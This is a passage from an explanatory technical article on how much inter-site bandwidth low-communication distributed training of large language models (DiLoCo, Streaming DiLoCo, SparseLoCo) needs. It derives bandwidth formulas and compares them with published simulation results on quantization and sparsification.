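# How much bandwidth training a large model across separate sites needs when the sites synchronize rarely

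## Why training at several sites needs a link between them

Training a large language model means fitting a program that predicts text to a body of example text. The calculation is far too big for one chip, so developers split it among thousands of chips, which have to exchange intermediate results as they go. These chips are usually in one data center, connected by short, fast cables. If developers spread the work over data centers in different cities, the results have to travel over long-distance links that carry much less data per second. The speed those links need depends heavily on how often the data centers exchange results, which can be at every step of the calculation or only once in several hundred steps.

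The main reason to train across several sites is electricity. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by the research group Epoch AI, cites projections of training clusters that draw 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, and few places on the US grid could supply even half of that to one new data center. As a solution, it describes a hypothetical run spread over 23 sites, each next to a gas power plant with a few hundred megawatts to spare. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single large campus wherever they can get the power, because long links add engineering work and more things that can break. Smaller organizations that own no large data center also want to train across sites so they can pool computers that already exist in many places.

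A *site* is a data center or group of machines with fast links inside it and slower links to the others.

### What one training step does

A language model consists of a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations and a long list of adjustable numbers, called *parameters* or weights. A model's size is its number of parameters, so a "1B" model has one billion. Text enters the model as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and during training the model predicts each token from the ones before it.

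Training repeats a cycle that *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, Hugging Face's guide to training on large clusters, divides into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimization step. The forward pass runs a batch of text through the model to produce predictions. A single number, the loss, measures how far those predictions are from the real text. The backward pass calculates, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. These values form the *gradient*, which has one entry per parameter.

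In the last part of the cycle, a rule called the *optimizer* turns the gradient into new weights. The simplest rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. Most language models are trained with AdamW, which also keeps two running averages for every parameter. One trip through the cycle is a step. Each step processes one batch of text, which Hugging Face puts at 4 million to 60 million tokens in recent practice.

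### Why builders put the chips in one place

A batch is easy to divide because the model can process each piece of text independently. In *data-parallel training*, several full copies of the model, or *replicas*, each compute a gradient on their own share of the batch. The gradients differ because the texts differ, so the replicas would drift apart if each applied only its own. Instead, they first average their gradients through an *all-reduce*, an operation that gives every participant the average (or sum) of everyone's numbers. They then all make the same update and stay identical. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, still describe this as the default way to train large language models.

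The drawback is that every exchange covers the whole model. A replica with a billion parameters has a billion gradient entries to share after each step, however little text it has just processed. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, explains that computing time grows with the amount of text each chip handles per step, while communication time does not depend on it. Larger batches therefore reduce communication time relative to computing time, but beyond some batch size the extra text improves the gradient less and less.

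A replica of a large model needs many chips. How To Scale Your Model estimates that one of Google's TPU v5p chips, with 96 gigabytes of memory, can train a model of at most roughly 9 billion parameters, even before counting the memory that the text takes up. Chips within a site therefore divide the model among themselves as well as the text, and one common way of dividing the model requires them to communicate at every layer of the network. In the arrangement considered here, each site holds one complete replica, so the layer-by-layer traffic stays within the site and only the gradients, or something of the same size, have to cross between sites.

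Even that is a heavy load if it recurs at every step. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports that in ordinary training the chips send data every few hundred milliseconds, so builders must power several thousand devices at the same location and join them with high-bandwidth cables. Links between locations are slower and much more variable. *State-of-the-Art in Globally-Distributed Training* (2024), by Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on scattered computers, gives a range of 0.2 to 100 gigabits per second between clusters, compared with up to 800 between machines inside one.

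A home internet connection is far too slow for exchanging a large model's gradients at every training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters that was trained in about 235,000 steps. Over a typical home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second, one exchange of full-precision gradients would take 8 days, and the whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

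Exchanging data between distant buildings at every training step is still possible. Google trained Gemini Ultra with data parallelism across several data centers, according to Prime Intellect, but it used a private network that few others could match. For those without such a network, the obvious remedy is to exchange data less often.

### One round of DiLoCo

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, places M replicas of the model, one at each site. The replicas train independently for H steps each, so their weights diverge, and DiLoCo then synchronizes them. A *round* runs as follows.

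1. Every site copies the same starting weights, θ. In the first round these can be random numbers or the weights of a partly trained model.
2. Each site takes H ordinary training steps on its own portion of the text, normally with AdamW. These are the *inner steps*, and no site needs to hear from another while they last.
3. Each site subtracts its final weights from the starting weights. For site m, which ended at θₘ, the difference is Δₘ = θ − θₘ. This is its *outer gradient*.
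4. The sites average their outer gradients through an all-reduce: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. A second optimizer, the *outer optimizer*, treats Δ as if it were a gradient and applies it to the starting weights θ.
6. The result becomes the new starting point at every site, and the next round begins.

Suppose one weight starts the round at 0.50 and ends it at 0.44 at one site and 0.48 at the other. The outer gradients are 0.06 and 0.02, which average to 0.04. Subtracting 0.04 from 0.50 gives 0.46, which is also the average of the two final values.

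DiLoCo's outer optimizer uses Nesterov momentum, which adds part of the movement from earlier rounds to this average. A weight that has been falling round after round therefore falls further than the latest average alone would take it. Douillard and colleagues also tried plain SGD and Adam as the outer optimizer, and both performed poorly.

The outer gradient sums up hundreds of steps of learning, but like an ordinary gradient, it has one number per parameter. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* that a single exchange therefore sends as much data as one in data-parallel training. The method reduces traffic by making that exchange only once every H steps. AdamW's running averages, which hold twice as many numbers as the model itself, don't have to be sent because each replica keeps its own. The new weights don't have to be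 sent either if every site runs its own copy of the outer optimizer on the same averaged outer gradient, since all the sites then compute the same weights.

H, the number of inner steps between exchanges, determines how often the sites communicate. Douillard and colleagues chose 500, which lengthened the interval between exchanges from a few hundred milliseconds to a few minutes. Charles and colleagues used 30 in most of their experiments. With H = 1 and plain SGD as the inner optimizer, the method becomes data-parallel training. A larger H reduces traffic but gives the replicas more time to diverge, which somewhat lowers the quality of the finished model.

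The idea of averaging only occasionally, usually called *local SGD*, predates DiLoCo. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced a version for data that stays on people's phones, which cut the number of exchanges by a factor of 10 to 100. *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) proved that local SGD can learn as fast as averaging at every step on a mathematically simple class of problems. DiLoCo applied the idea to transformer language models in 2023, with hundreds of steps per round and an outer optimizer, which earlier attempts at local SGD on language models had mostly lacked.

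### Bits, bytes and delay

Network engineers measure data in bits, while people who work with computer memory use bytes of eight bits each. A parameter in the common 16-bit format takes up 2 bytes. A link of 1 gigabit per second (1 Gbit/s, a billion bits each second) moves 0.125 gigabytes per second. The abbreviations Gb and GB are easy to confuse, and doing so throws an estimate off by a factor of eight. Speeds below are in bits per second.

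*Link speed*, W, is the usable bandwidth between a site and the others, in bits per second. Latency is the time a signal takes to travel from one end of the link to the other, and it depends largely on distance. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel one kilometer of optical fiber, so a signal takes 24 milliseconds to cover the 4,800 kilometers of fiber in Epoch AI's hypothetical network. Laying more fiber raises the bandwidth but does not change the latency. Bandwidth matters far more when sites exchange a whole model over an ordinary link, because sending several billion bits takes much longer than the delay before the first one arrives.

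*Compute utilization*, u, is the share of elapsed time that a site spends computing rather than waiting for data. It is another measure of whether a link is fast enough. At a utilization of 0.8, the chips are idle 20% of the time. Idle chips cost as much to buy as busy ones, so a developer wants u close to 1.

### A model with one billion parameters

In an example from Prime Intellect, a model with 1 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 16 gigabits, or 2 gigabytes. Sending it over a 1 Gbit/s link takes at least 16 seconds.

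Suppose two sites train this model together over a link that runs at 1 Gbit/s in each direction. Each site sends its 16 gigabits to the other while receiving the same amount. Suppose also that a training step takes 4 seconds of computing and that both sites stop work during the transfer. The 4 seconds are arbitrary; a site with more chips would finish computing sooner and spend a larger share of its time waiting.

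| | Exchange after every step | Exchange after every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Computing between exchanges | 4 seconds | 400 seconds |
| Waiting per exchange | 16 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Compute utilization | 20% | 96% |
| Time for 10,000 steps | 56 hours | 12 hours |
| Data each site sends in 10,000 steps | 20,000 gigabytes | 200 gigabytes |

If the sites exchange data after every step, the chips at both sites are idle four fifths of the time. Exchanging once per hundred steps over the same link keeps them busy 96% of the time. To reach 96% while exchanging after every step, each transfer would have to finish in 0.16 seconds, which requires a link of 100 Gbit/s. Latency matters little, because a signal would take 5 milliseconds to travel between sites 1,000 kilometers apart, while sending the data over the slower link takes 16 seconds.

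The link in the right-hand column is idle for 400 seconds and then runs at full capacity for 16. A Google team notes in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) that DiLoCo divides total traffic by H but does not reduce peak demand. Sending the same 16 gigabits evenly over the 400 seconds of computing would require only 0.04 Gbit/s. A link that slow would be enough for sites that could keep training during the transfer. It is of little use to sites that stop and wait, because each transfer would take as long as the computing and utilization would fall to 50%.

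## The formula for the required link speed

The link speed a site needs depends on how much data it sends each round, how long it computes before sending, and how much idle time the developer will accept.

The main example below is a model the size of Meta's Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters (N). Two sites train it (M = 2), synchronize every 100 steps (H = 100) and send 16 bits per parameter (b = 16). Each step takes 26 seconds of computing (t = 26), the value Charles and colleagues used to simulate this model.

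### Deriving the formula

1. In one synchronization, each site sends V = 2(1 − 1/M)Nb bits. The factor 2(1 − 1/M) comes from the way an all-reduce shares out the averaging. It equals 1 for two sites and approaches 2 as more sites join. In the example, V is 405 billion × 16, which is 6.48 trillion bits or 6.48 terabits.
2. Before the exchange, each site computes for Ht seconds. Here that is 100 × 26 = 2,600 seconds, or about 43 minutes.
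3. A link of speed W carries the payload in V/W seconds. At 10 Gbit/s this takes 648 seconds, or about 11 minutes. Each site receives data while it sends, so W is the speed in each direction.
4. If the sites stop training during the transfer, a round lasts Ht + V/W seconds, and compute utilization is u = Ht / (Ht + V/W). At 10 Gbit/s it is 2,600 / 3,248, or 80%.
5. Solving for W gives the speed needed for a chosen utilization:

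W = (V / Ht) × u / (1 − u)

V/Ht is the base speed, at which sending the payload takes as long as computing the round. In the example it is 6,480 gigabits divided by 2,600 seconds, or about 2.5 Gbit/s. Sites that stop computing during the transfer reach 50% utilization at this speed. To reach a target utilization u, they need u/(1 − u) times the base speed, a factor that rises steeply as u approaches 1.

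| Target utilization | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier, u/(1 − u) | 1 | 4 | 9 | 19 | 99 |
| Link speed for the 405B example (Gbit/s) | 2.5 | 10 | 22 | 47 | 247 |
| Longest acceptable transfer (seconds) | 2,600 | 650 | 289 | 137 | 26 |
| Time added to the training run | 100% | 25% | 11% | 5% | 1% |

Raising utilization from 95% to 99% shortens the run by about 4% but requires a link more than five times as fast. A bandwidth requirement therefore means little without the assumed utilization, because 2.5 and 247 Gbit/s are both correct for the same training run at different utilizations.

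The other quantities have a simpler effect. Doubling the number of parameters or the bits per parameter doubles the required speed, while doubling the steps per round or the time per step halves it. A developer whose link speed is fixed can turn the formula around and solve for H:

H = V / (Wt) × u / (1 − u)

At 95% utilization, the 405B example needs about 47 steps per round on a 100 Gbit/s link, 474 on a 10 Gbit/s link and 4,735 on a 1 Gbit/s link.

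### Adding latency

If ε is the latency of the link in seconds, a synchronization takes V/W + ε, and the formula becomes:

W = V / (Ht(1 − u)/u − ε)

Latency is negligible when it is much shorter than the term Ht(1 − u)/u, which is the longest acceptable transfer time from the table above. In the 405B example, the transfer can take up to 137 seconds at 95% utilization, so a delay of 10 milliseconds raises the required speed by less than 0.01%. At 99% utilization the limit is 26 seconds, and the same delay raises the required speed by about 0.04%. Even if the sites sent the model in 100 pieces and each piece incurred its own delay, the total delay would be only one second.

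Latency matters for small models that synchronize often. Suppose each step takes 0.1 seconds and the sites exchange data after every step. A delay of 10 milliseconds then limits utilization to 0.1 / 0.11, or 91%, however fast the link is. If they exchange data every 100 steps instead, the limit rises to 99.9%.

### Training during the transfer

If the sites keep training during the transfer and spread it evenly over the whole round, a link speed of V/Ht is enough for full utilization. The 405B example then needs 2.5 Gbit/s. If the sites stop and wait for the transfer instead, it needs 47 Gbit/s to reach 95% utilization.

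Below the base speed, the link determines the length of a round, which is V/W seconds, and utilization is WHt/V. At 2 Gbit/s, sites that train during the transfer reach 80% utilization, while sites that wait reach 45%. Under any schedule, an average rate below V/Ht leaves the chips idle some of the time, because the sites would otherwise produce data faster than the link could carry it.

The requirement rises if the transfer has to fit into part of the round. When only a fraction f of the round is available, full utilization requires:

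W = V / (f × Ht)

If the sites had to send the whole 405B model during a single 26-second step, f would be 1/100 and they would need 249 Gbit/s, slightly more than they need for 99% utilization when they stop and wait. Streaming DiLoCo, the variant with overlapping communication, avoids needing this much bandwidth by dividing the model into fragments and sending them at different times in the round.

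The system in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* keeps the link busy almost all the time. It divides the model into 24 fragments, sends one each step and allows two steps to synchronize each one. For a model with 5 billion parameters at 16 bits each, 24 steps per round and one-second steps, Nb/Ht is 80 gigabits divided by 24 seconds, or 3.3 Gbit/s. The paper's simulation also gives 3.3 Gbit/s, for 95% utilization, and 0.84 Gbit/s with 4 bits per parameter.

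In practice, waiting for other sites takes up some of the available time. Decoupled DiLoCo calculates the spare time, or slack, as the length of the two steps minus the time needed to hear from enough sites and to synchronize the fragment. If the slack is negative, the transfer does not fit in the available time.

Training during the transfer lowers the required bandwidth, but each site then works with weights that lack the latest contributions from other sites. This can slightly reduce the quality of the model.

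### A model of total training time

Charles and colleagues use similar equations to estimate how long an entire training run takes. They first calculate the computing time. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so R chips that each perform Q operations per second need at least 6ND/(RQ) seconds. They set Q to 300 trillion.

They then add the communication time. For DiLoCo with two or more replicas and T steps in total, it is at least:

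[(2Nb/W₀)(1 − M/R) + ε₀] × T + [(2Nb/W₁)(1 − 1/R) + ε₁] × T/H

W₀ and ε₀ are the bandwidth and latency inside a site, and W₁ and ε₁ are the bandwidth and latency between sites. The original leaves out b, which is needed here to convert parameters into bits. The first part covers the exchanges that chips inside each site make at every step. The second covers the exchanges between sites, which happen once every H steps.

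The second part has the same form as V/W + ε, but it uses the number of chips, R, where V uses the number of sites, M. With two sites and thousands of chips, 2(1 − 1/M) is 1 and 2(1 − 1/R) is almost 2, so the equation gives about twice the transfer time for the same bandwidth.

Charles and colleagues also define bandwidth differently. Their W₁ is the bandwidth between a pair of chips, whereas W here is the speed of a site's whole connection. *(Streaming) DiLoCo Simulator*, an unofficial online calculator based on their equations, multiplies the bandwidth per chip by the number of chips at a site to find the capacity needed if all of them send at full speed. For 1,000 chips at 10 Gbit/s each, this would be 10,000 Gbit/s.

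Charles and colleagues tested three imaginary networks, and they stress that none represents a real system. Treating each bandwidth as the speed of a site's whole connection gives the following results for the 405B example:

| Network | Bandwidth | Latency | Transfer time | Compute utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-bandwidth | 10 Gbit/s | 10 ms | 648 s | 80% |
| Medium-bandwidth | 100 Gbit/s | 1 ms | 65 s | 97.6% |
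| High-bandwidth | 400 Gbit/s | 0.1 ms | 16 s | 99.4% |

These utilizations leave out communication inside the site, which the formula for W treats as part of the step time. Charles and colleagues count it separately, which gives a rule of thumb that exchanges between sites account for at most half of all communication time if H is at least W₀/W₁. With 400 Gbit/s inside the sites and 10 Gbit/s between them, H would have to be at least 40. Utilization could still be low, because both kinds of communication could be slow compared with computing.

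### What the simulations found

For their estimates of link speed, Charles and colleagues used a different tool, a simulator that Douillard and colleagues built for their paper on Streaming DiLoCo. The simulator represents training as a network of tasks, some of which have to finish before others can start. Each layer of the model has four tasks per step:

- the forward pass;
- the part of the backward pass that calculates gradients for the layer's own parameters;
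- the part of the backward pass that carries the error signal to the layer before it;
- the transfer of the layer's gradients or outer gradients.

A model with L layers has 4L − 1 tasks per step, because the first layer has no earlier layer to send an error signal to. Given a step time and a link speed, the simulator calculates how much of the total time is spent computing. It ignores the limited bandwidth between chips inside a site, which Douillard and colleagues acknowledge is an imperfection.

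Charles and colleagues simulated a standard 10B model, Llama 3 405B and the 671B DeepSeek-V3. The table gives the link speed, in Gbit/s, needed to reach each level of utilization. The rows with H = 1 also apply to data-parallel training, which gave identical results.

| Model and step time | H | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10B, 0.8 s | 1 | 104.8 | 184.2 | 222.3 | 222.3 | 390.7 |
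| 10B, 0.8 s | 10 | 16.0 | 49.4 | 86.8 | 152.6 | 222.3 |
| 10B, 0.8 s | 50 | 3.0 | 11.0 | 23.3 | 41.0 | 126.5 |
| 10B, 0.8 s | 100 | 1.4 | 6.2 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 86.8 |
| 10B, 0.8 s | 300 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 9.1 | 41.0 |
| 405B, 26 s | 1 | 126.5 | 222.3 | 268.3 | 323.8 | 323.8 |
| 405B, 26 s | 10 | 19.3 | 72.0 | 126.5 | 184.2 | 268.3 |
| 405B, 26 s | 50 | 3.6 | 13.3 | 28.1 | 59.6 | 184.2 |
| 405B, 26 s | 100 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 16.0 | 33.9 | 126.5 |
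| 405B, 26 s | 300 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 13.3 | 59.6 |
| 671B, 20 s | 1 | 323.8 | 569.0 | 686.6 | 686.6 | over 1,000 |
| 671B, 20 s | 10 | 49.4 | 152.6 | 268.3 | 390.7 | 686.6 |
| 671B, 20 s | 50 | 7.5 | 33.9 | 72.0 | 126.5 | 390.7 |
| 671B, 20 s | 100 | 4.3 | 16.0 | 41.0 | 72.0 | 268.3 |
| 671B, 20 s | 300 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 13.3 | 28.1 | 126.5 |

The 405B model has about 40 times as many parameters as the 10B model but needs a link at most 1.5 times as fast, because its steps take more than 30 times as long. DeepSeek-V3 needs a link roughly twice as fast as Llama 3 does. It uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, which keeps its steps short, but the sites have to exchange all 671 billion.

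Douillard and colleagues had earlier simulated models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. They compared data-parallel training with ordinary DiLoCo and three versions of Streaming DiLoCo. The first version sends the model in fragments, the second also trains during the transfer, and the third also sends only 4 bits per parameter. All the DiLoCo rows use H = 100, and speeds are in Gbit/s.

| Model and step time | Method | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
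|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 0.1 s | Data-parallel | 86.8 | 152.6 | 184.2 | 222.3 | 569.0 |
| 1B, 0.1 s | DiLoCo | 1.4 | 6.2 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 86.8 |
| 1B, 0.1 s | Streaming | 1.4 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 16.0 | 28.1 |
| 1B, 0.1 s | Streaming, overlapped | 1.4 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 9.1 | 11.0 |
| 1B, 0.1 s | Streaming, overlapped, 4 bits | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 10B, 0.8 s | Data-parallel | 104.8 | 222.3 | 222.3 | 268.3 | 471.5 |
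| 10B, 0.8 s | DiLoCo | 1.7 | 7.5 | 16.0 | 33.9 | 104.8 |
| 10B, 0.8 s | Streaming | 1.7 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 13.3 | 19.3 |
| 10B, 0.8 s | Streaming, overlapped | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 7.5 |
| 10B, 0.8 s | Streaming, overlapped, 4 bits | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 100B, 4.9 s | Data-parallel | 184.2 | 323.8 | 390.7 | 390.7 | 471.5 |
| 100B, 4.9 s | DiLoCo | 3.0 | 11.0 | 23.3 | 49.4 | 184.2 |
| 100B, 4.9 s | Streaming | 2.4 | 6.2 | 9.1 | 11.0 | 19.3 |
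| 100B, 4.9 s | Streaming, overlapped | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 100B, 4.9 s | Streaming, overlapped, 4 bits | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Sending the model in fragments and training during the transfer make little difference at 50% utilization but a very large one at 99%. For the 100B model at 99%, fragments reduce the required link speed from 184.2 to 19.3 Gbit/s, and training during the transfer reduces it further to 5.2 Gbit/s. Sending 4 bits per parameter, which unlike the other two changes reduces the amount of data, brings it down to 1.4 Gbit/s.

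With overlap, the link speed needed for 99% utilization falls with model size, from 11.0 Gbit/s for the 1B model to 7.5 for 10B and 5.2 for 100B, even though the base speed rises from 1.6 to 2.0 and 3.3 Gbit/s. This is probably because larger models keep the link active for more of the round. Each fragment has three layers and about one step to cross the link, and the models have 8, 16 and 36 fragments. The smallest model's link is therefore idle for most of the round and has to be fast when a fragment is ready.

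### Why the simulated speeds are lower than the formula

For the 405B example, the formula gives a higher speed than the simulation at every level of utilization, from about 25% more at the lowest level to almost twice as much at the highest. Neither paper compares its results with a formula like this one, so the explanations below are inferences from the published numbers.

A different payload is unlikely to be the cause. The papers do not state how many bits per parameter the simulator uses for ordinary transfers, but another result from Douillard and colleagues suggests 16. They estimate that data-parallel training of a 1B model on 25 billion tokens takes 0.67 hours of computing and 109 hours in total over a 1 Gbit/s link. The formula gives a total of 108 hours with 16 bits per parameter and 0.1-second steps.

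A more likely cause is that the simulator lets some of the transfer overlap with the backward pass. The backward pass starts at the last layer and moves toward the first, so the sites can send data from the later layers while the chips are still working on the earlier ones. The data-parallel results are hard to explain otherwise. If the sites stopped for the whole transfer after every step, the 405B model would need about 24,700 Gbit/s for 99% utilization, but the simulation gives 323.8 Gbit/s.

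This overlap can be added to the formula. If the three computing tasks for each layer take equally long, the backward pass takes two thirds of a step. DiLoCo can then hide up to 2t/3 seconds of transfer in the last step of each round, and the required speed becomes:

W = V / (Ht(1 − u)/u + 2t/3)

| 405B example, H = 100 (Gbit/s) | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, sites stop for the whole transfer | 2.5 | 10.0 | 22.4 | 47.4 | 246.7 |
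| Formula, with overlap in the last backward pass | 2.5 | 9.7 | 21.2 | 42.0 | 148.6 |
| Published simulation | 2.0 | 7.5 | 16.0 | 33.9 | 126.5 |

The overlap saves about 17 seconds per round. That hardly matters at 50% utilization, where the transfer can take 2,600 seconds, but it matters a lot at 99%, where the transfer can take only 26 seconds without the overlap.

The adjusted formula also explains why synchronizing less often helps so little at 99% utilization in the simulation. Going from H = 1 to H = 100 reduces the bandwidth required for the 405B model by a factor of 63 at 50% utilization, but only by 2.6 at 99%. Data-parallel training can overlap some of its transfer with every backward pass, while DiLoCo can do so only once per round. At 99% utilization, the formula allows a transfer of about 18 seconds with H = 1 and 44 seconds with H = 100, a ratio of 2.5.

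Most of the remaining difference probably comes from rounding. Kale, Douillard and Donchev (2025) used the same simulator in *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* and tried link speeds from 0.1 to 1,000 Gbit/s. The speeds in both tables above match a series of 50 values across that range, each about 21% higher than the one before, including 13.3, 16.0, 19.3, 23.3, 28.1 and 33.9. The simulator could not return a value between two of these, which would also explain why the same numbers appear so often for different models.

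The papers do not state how the published speeds were rounded when the exact answer fell between two values. If they were rounded down, they could be up to 17% too low. Rounding down fits Douillard and colleagues' ordinary DiLoCo results well, since all 15 are between 16% below and 1% above the adjusted formula.

The formula fits Charles and colleagues' 405B results less well: they are 15% to 24% below its predictions. Their results for the 10B model are also lower than those in Douillard and colleagues' earlier paper, although both papers used H = 100 and 0.8-second steps. At 95% utilization, for example, Charles and colleagues give 23.3 Gbit/s, while Douillard and colleagues give 33.9 Gbit/s. Some setting probably changed between the two papers, but neither mentions a change. A small part of the 405B difference may come from the step time, which Douillard and colleagues put at 26.9 seconds.

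Kale and colleagues' results for their own method are harder to reconcile with the formula. Their method gives the transfer a whole round to finish, so the minimum link speed for full utilization should be V/Ht. For a 100B model with 4 bits per parameter, H = 100 and 4.9-second steps, this is 400 gigabits divided by 490 seconds, or about 0.8 Gbit/s. But their simulation reaches 99% utilization at 0.4 Gbit/s. At that speed, only half the data would arrive before the next round's data was ready, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The safer figure for planning a link is 0.8 Gbit/s.

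## How much data each synchronization moves

The payload in the formula is V = 2(1 − 1/M)Nb, where M is the number of sites, N is the number of parameters, and b is the number of bits sent per parameter. The model fixes N, but developers can send far fewer bits per parameter and choose the route the data takes between sites.

### Parameters that a token does not use

A dense model such as Llama 3 405B uses every parameter to process every token. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Such a model has N parameters in total, but only N_a of them, the active parameters, process any one token.

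The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion, or about 5.5%, are active for any given token. For each token, the router scores every expert it can choose from and picks those with the highest scores, while shared experts process every token.

The weights that a token doesn't use are idle only for that token. After each step, DeepSeek's training program also makes the router less likely to pick overloaded experts and more likely to pick underloaded ones, which spreads the work. On average, one token in 18 uses a given weight. Epoch AI puts the batch at 63 million tokens, so that is about 3.5 million tokens per step. By the end of a round, practically every weight has changed at every site, so the sites have to average all 671 billion.

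Newer models use an even smaller share of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's (2026) model card lists 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters for V4 Pro, and 285 billion total and 13 billion active for V4 Flash. Franzen (2026) reports 1 trillion total and 49 billion active for Mistral's largest model, Large 4.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Total ÷ active | Payload for two sites at 16 bits (terabits) |
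|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 405 | 405 | 1 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 18 | 10.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,000 | 49 | 20 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 285 | 13 | 22 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 25.6 |

Computing time depends on a model's active parameters, and the payload depends on its total parameters. DeepSeek-V3 needs about one eleventh as much computing per token as Llama 3 405B but sends 66% more data. With the same chips and the same number of tokens per round, sites training DeepSeek-V3 would need links 18 times as fast. Charles and colleagues found a difference of only about a factor of two in their simulations because they assumed similar step times for the two models.

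Some systems keep different experts on different machines, and Epoch AI cites Learning@home and SPES as examples. In these systems, no machine needs a full copy of the model, so the formula for V does not apply.

### Fewer bits per parameter

Sites can *quantize* their outer gradients, rounding them to a shorter number format before sending them. Each site still trains at its usual precision. The table shows what this saves for two sites connected by a 10 Gbit/s link.

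| Bits per parameter | 405B payload (terabits) | Transfer time (minutes) | 671B payload (terabits) | Transfer time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 13.0 | 22 | 21.5 | 36 |
| 16 | 6.5 | 11 | 10.7 | 18 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 4.5 |

Douillard and colleagues used a four-bit format for Streaming DiLoCo. One bit holds the sign and three hold the exponent, which sets the rough size of the number. Four bits can represent at most 16 values, and because none are left for further digits, each size is twice the one below it. If two neighboring sizes are 0.0078 and 0.0156, the sites would send a change of 0.011 as 0.0078, which is 29% too small.

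Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 500 million parameters several times, varying only how they compressed the outer gradients. Rounding the values from 32 bits to 4 had no measurable effect on the loss or on accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a passage. Setting some of the values to zero instead made the model significantly worse.

The Streaming DiLoCo paper also compares its full method with data-parallel training on a 1B model. The two reached nearly the same loss after 25 billion tokens (2.66 and 2.67) and the same loss after 250 billion (2.45), although Streaming DiLoCo sent 400 times less data. A factor of 100 comes from synchronizing every 100 steps, and a factor of 4 from sending 4 bits where data-parallel training apparently sends 16. The published totals for the shorter run are 441 terabytes for data-parallel training and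 1.10 for Streaming DiLoCo, but the unit is probably wrong. Sending 441 terabytes over a 1 Gbit/s link would take about 980 hours, while the same table gives 109 hours for the whole run, which is much closer to the time needed to send 441 terabits.

### Sending only the largest changes

*Sparsification* sends nothing for most parameters. In top-k sparsification, each site keeps the k entries of its outer gradient that are largest in absolute value and treats the rest as zero.

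Each site must also send the position of every value it chooses. Identifying one parameter in a 72B model takes 37 bits, which is more than a full-precision value takes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a model this size. Participants divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and picked the 64 largest changes in each, so a position within a block takes only 12 bits. Each value takes another 2 bits, so a site sends 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits per block, or 0.22 bits per parameter.

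The whole update is then about 2 gigabytes, compared with 288 gigabytes at 32 bits per parameter. Lidin and colleagues report this reduction as more than 146 times. The update is 18 times smaller than it would be with a 4-bit value for every parameter.

Positions make up six sevenths of such a message. In theory, about 7.4 bits per position would be enough, but Lidin and colleagues found that getting close to this limit added too much overhead. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) present the underlying method, SparseLoCo, in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. They also describe a code that adds negligible running time and needs 6.6 bits per position when a site sends 128 values per block.

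Estimates of the savings from sending only some values are too optimistic if they leave out the data that identifies which values were sent. Epoch AI calculates that going from 8-bit to 4-bit values and sending only a quarter of them would let the same bandwidth support a model eight times as large. This assumes an average of 1 bit per parameter, but identifying which quarter was sent takes at least another 0.8 bits per parameter, so the gain is closer to a factor of four.

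### Error feedback

A site that threw away 98% of its outer gradient every round would lose much of what it had learned. With *error feedback*, it stores the unsent part and tries again later. In SparseLoCo, each site does the following at the end of a round:

1. It multiplies the leftovers from earlier rounds by 0.95 and adds the new outer gradient.
2. It picks the largest entries of the result, rounds them to 2 bits and sends them.
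3. It subtracts what it sent and stores the remainder for the next round.

Suppose one weight changes by 0.02 in every round, while an entry has to reach about 0.05 to be among the largest in its block. The stored value is 0.02 after the first round and 0.039 after the second. In the third round it reaches 0.057, and the site sends it. The 5% reduction per round has removed about 0.003 from the total change of 0.06. Because the site subtracts the rounded value, the remainder also includes the rounding error, which later rounds can correct.

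### Why dropping values failed in one study and worked in another

Douillard and colleagues tested top-k and two methods that drop values at random, and the random methods did worse. They describe no error feedback, so whatever a site dropped was lost.

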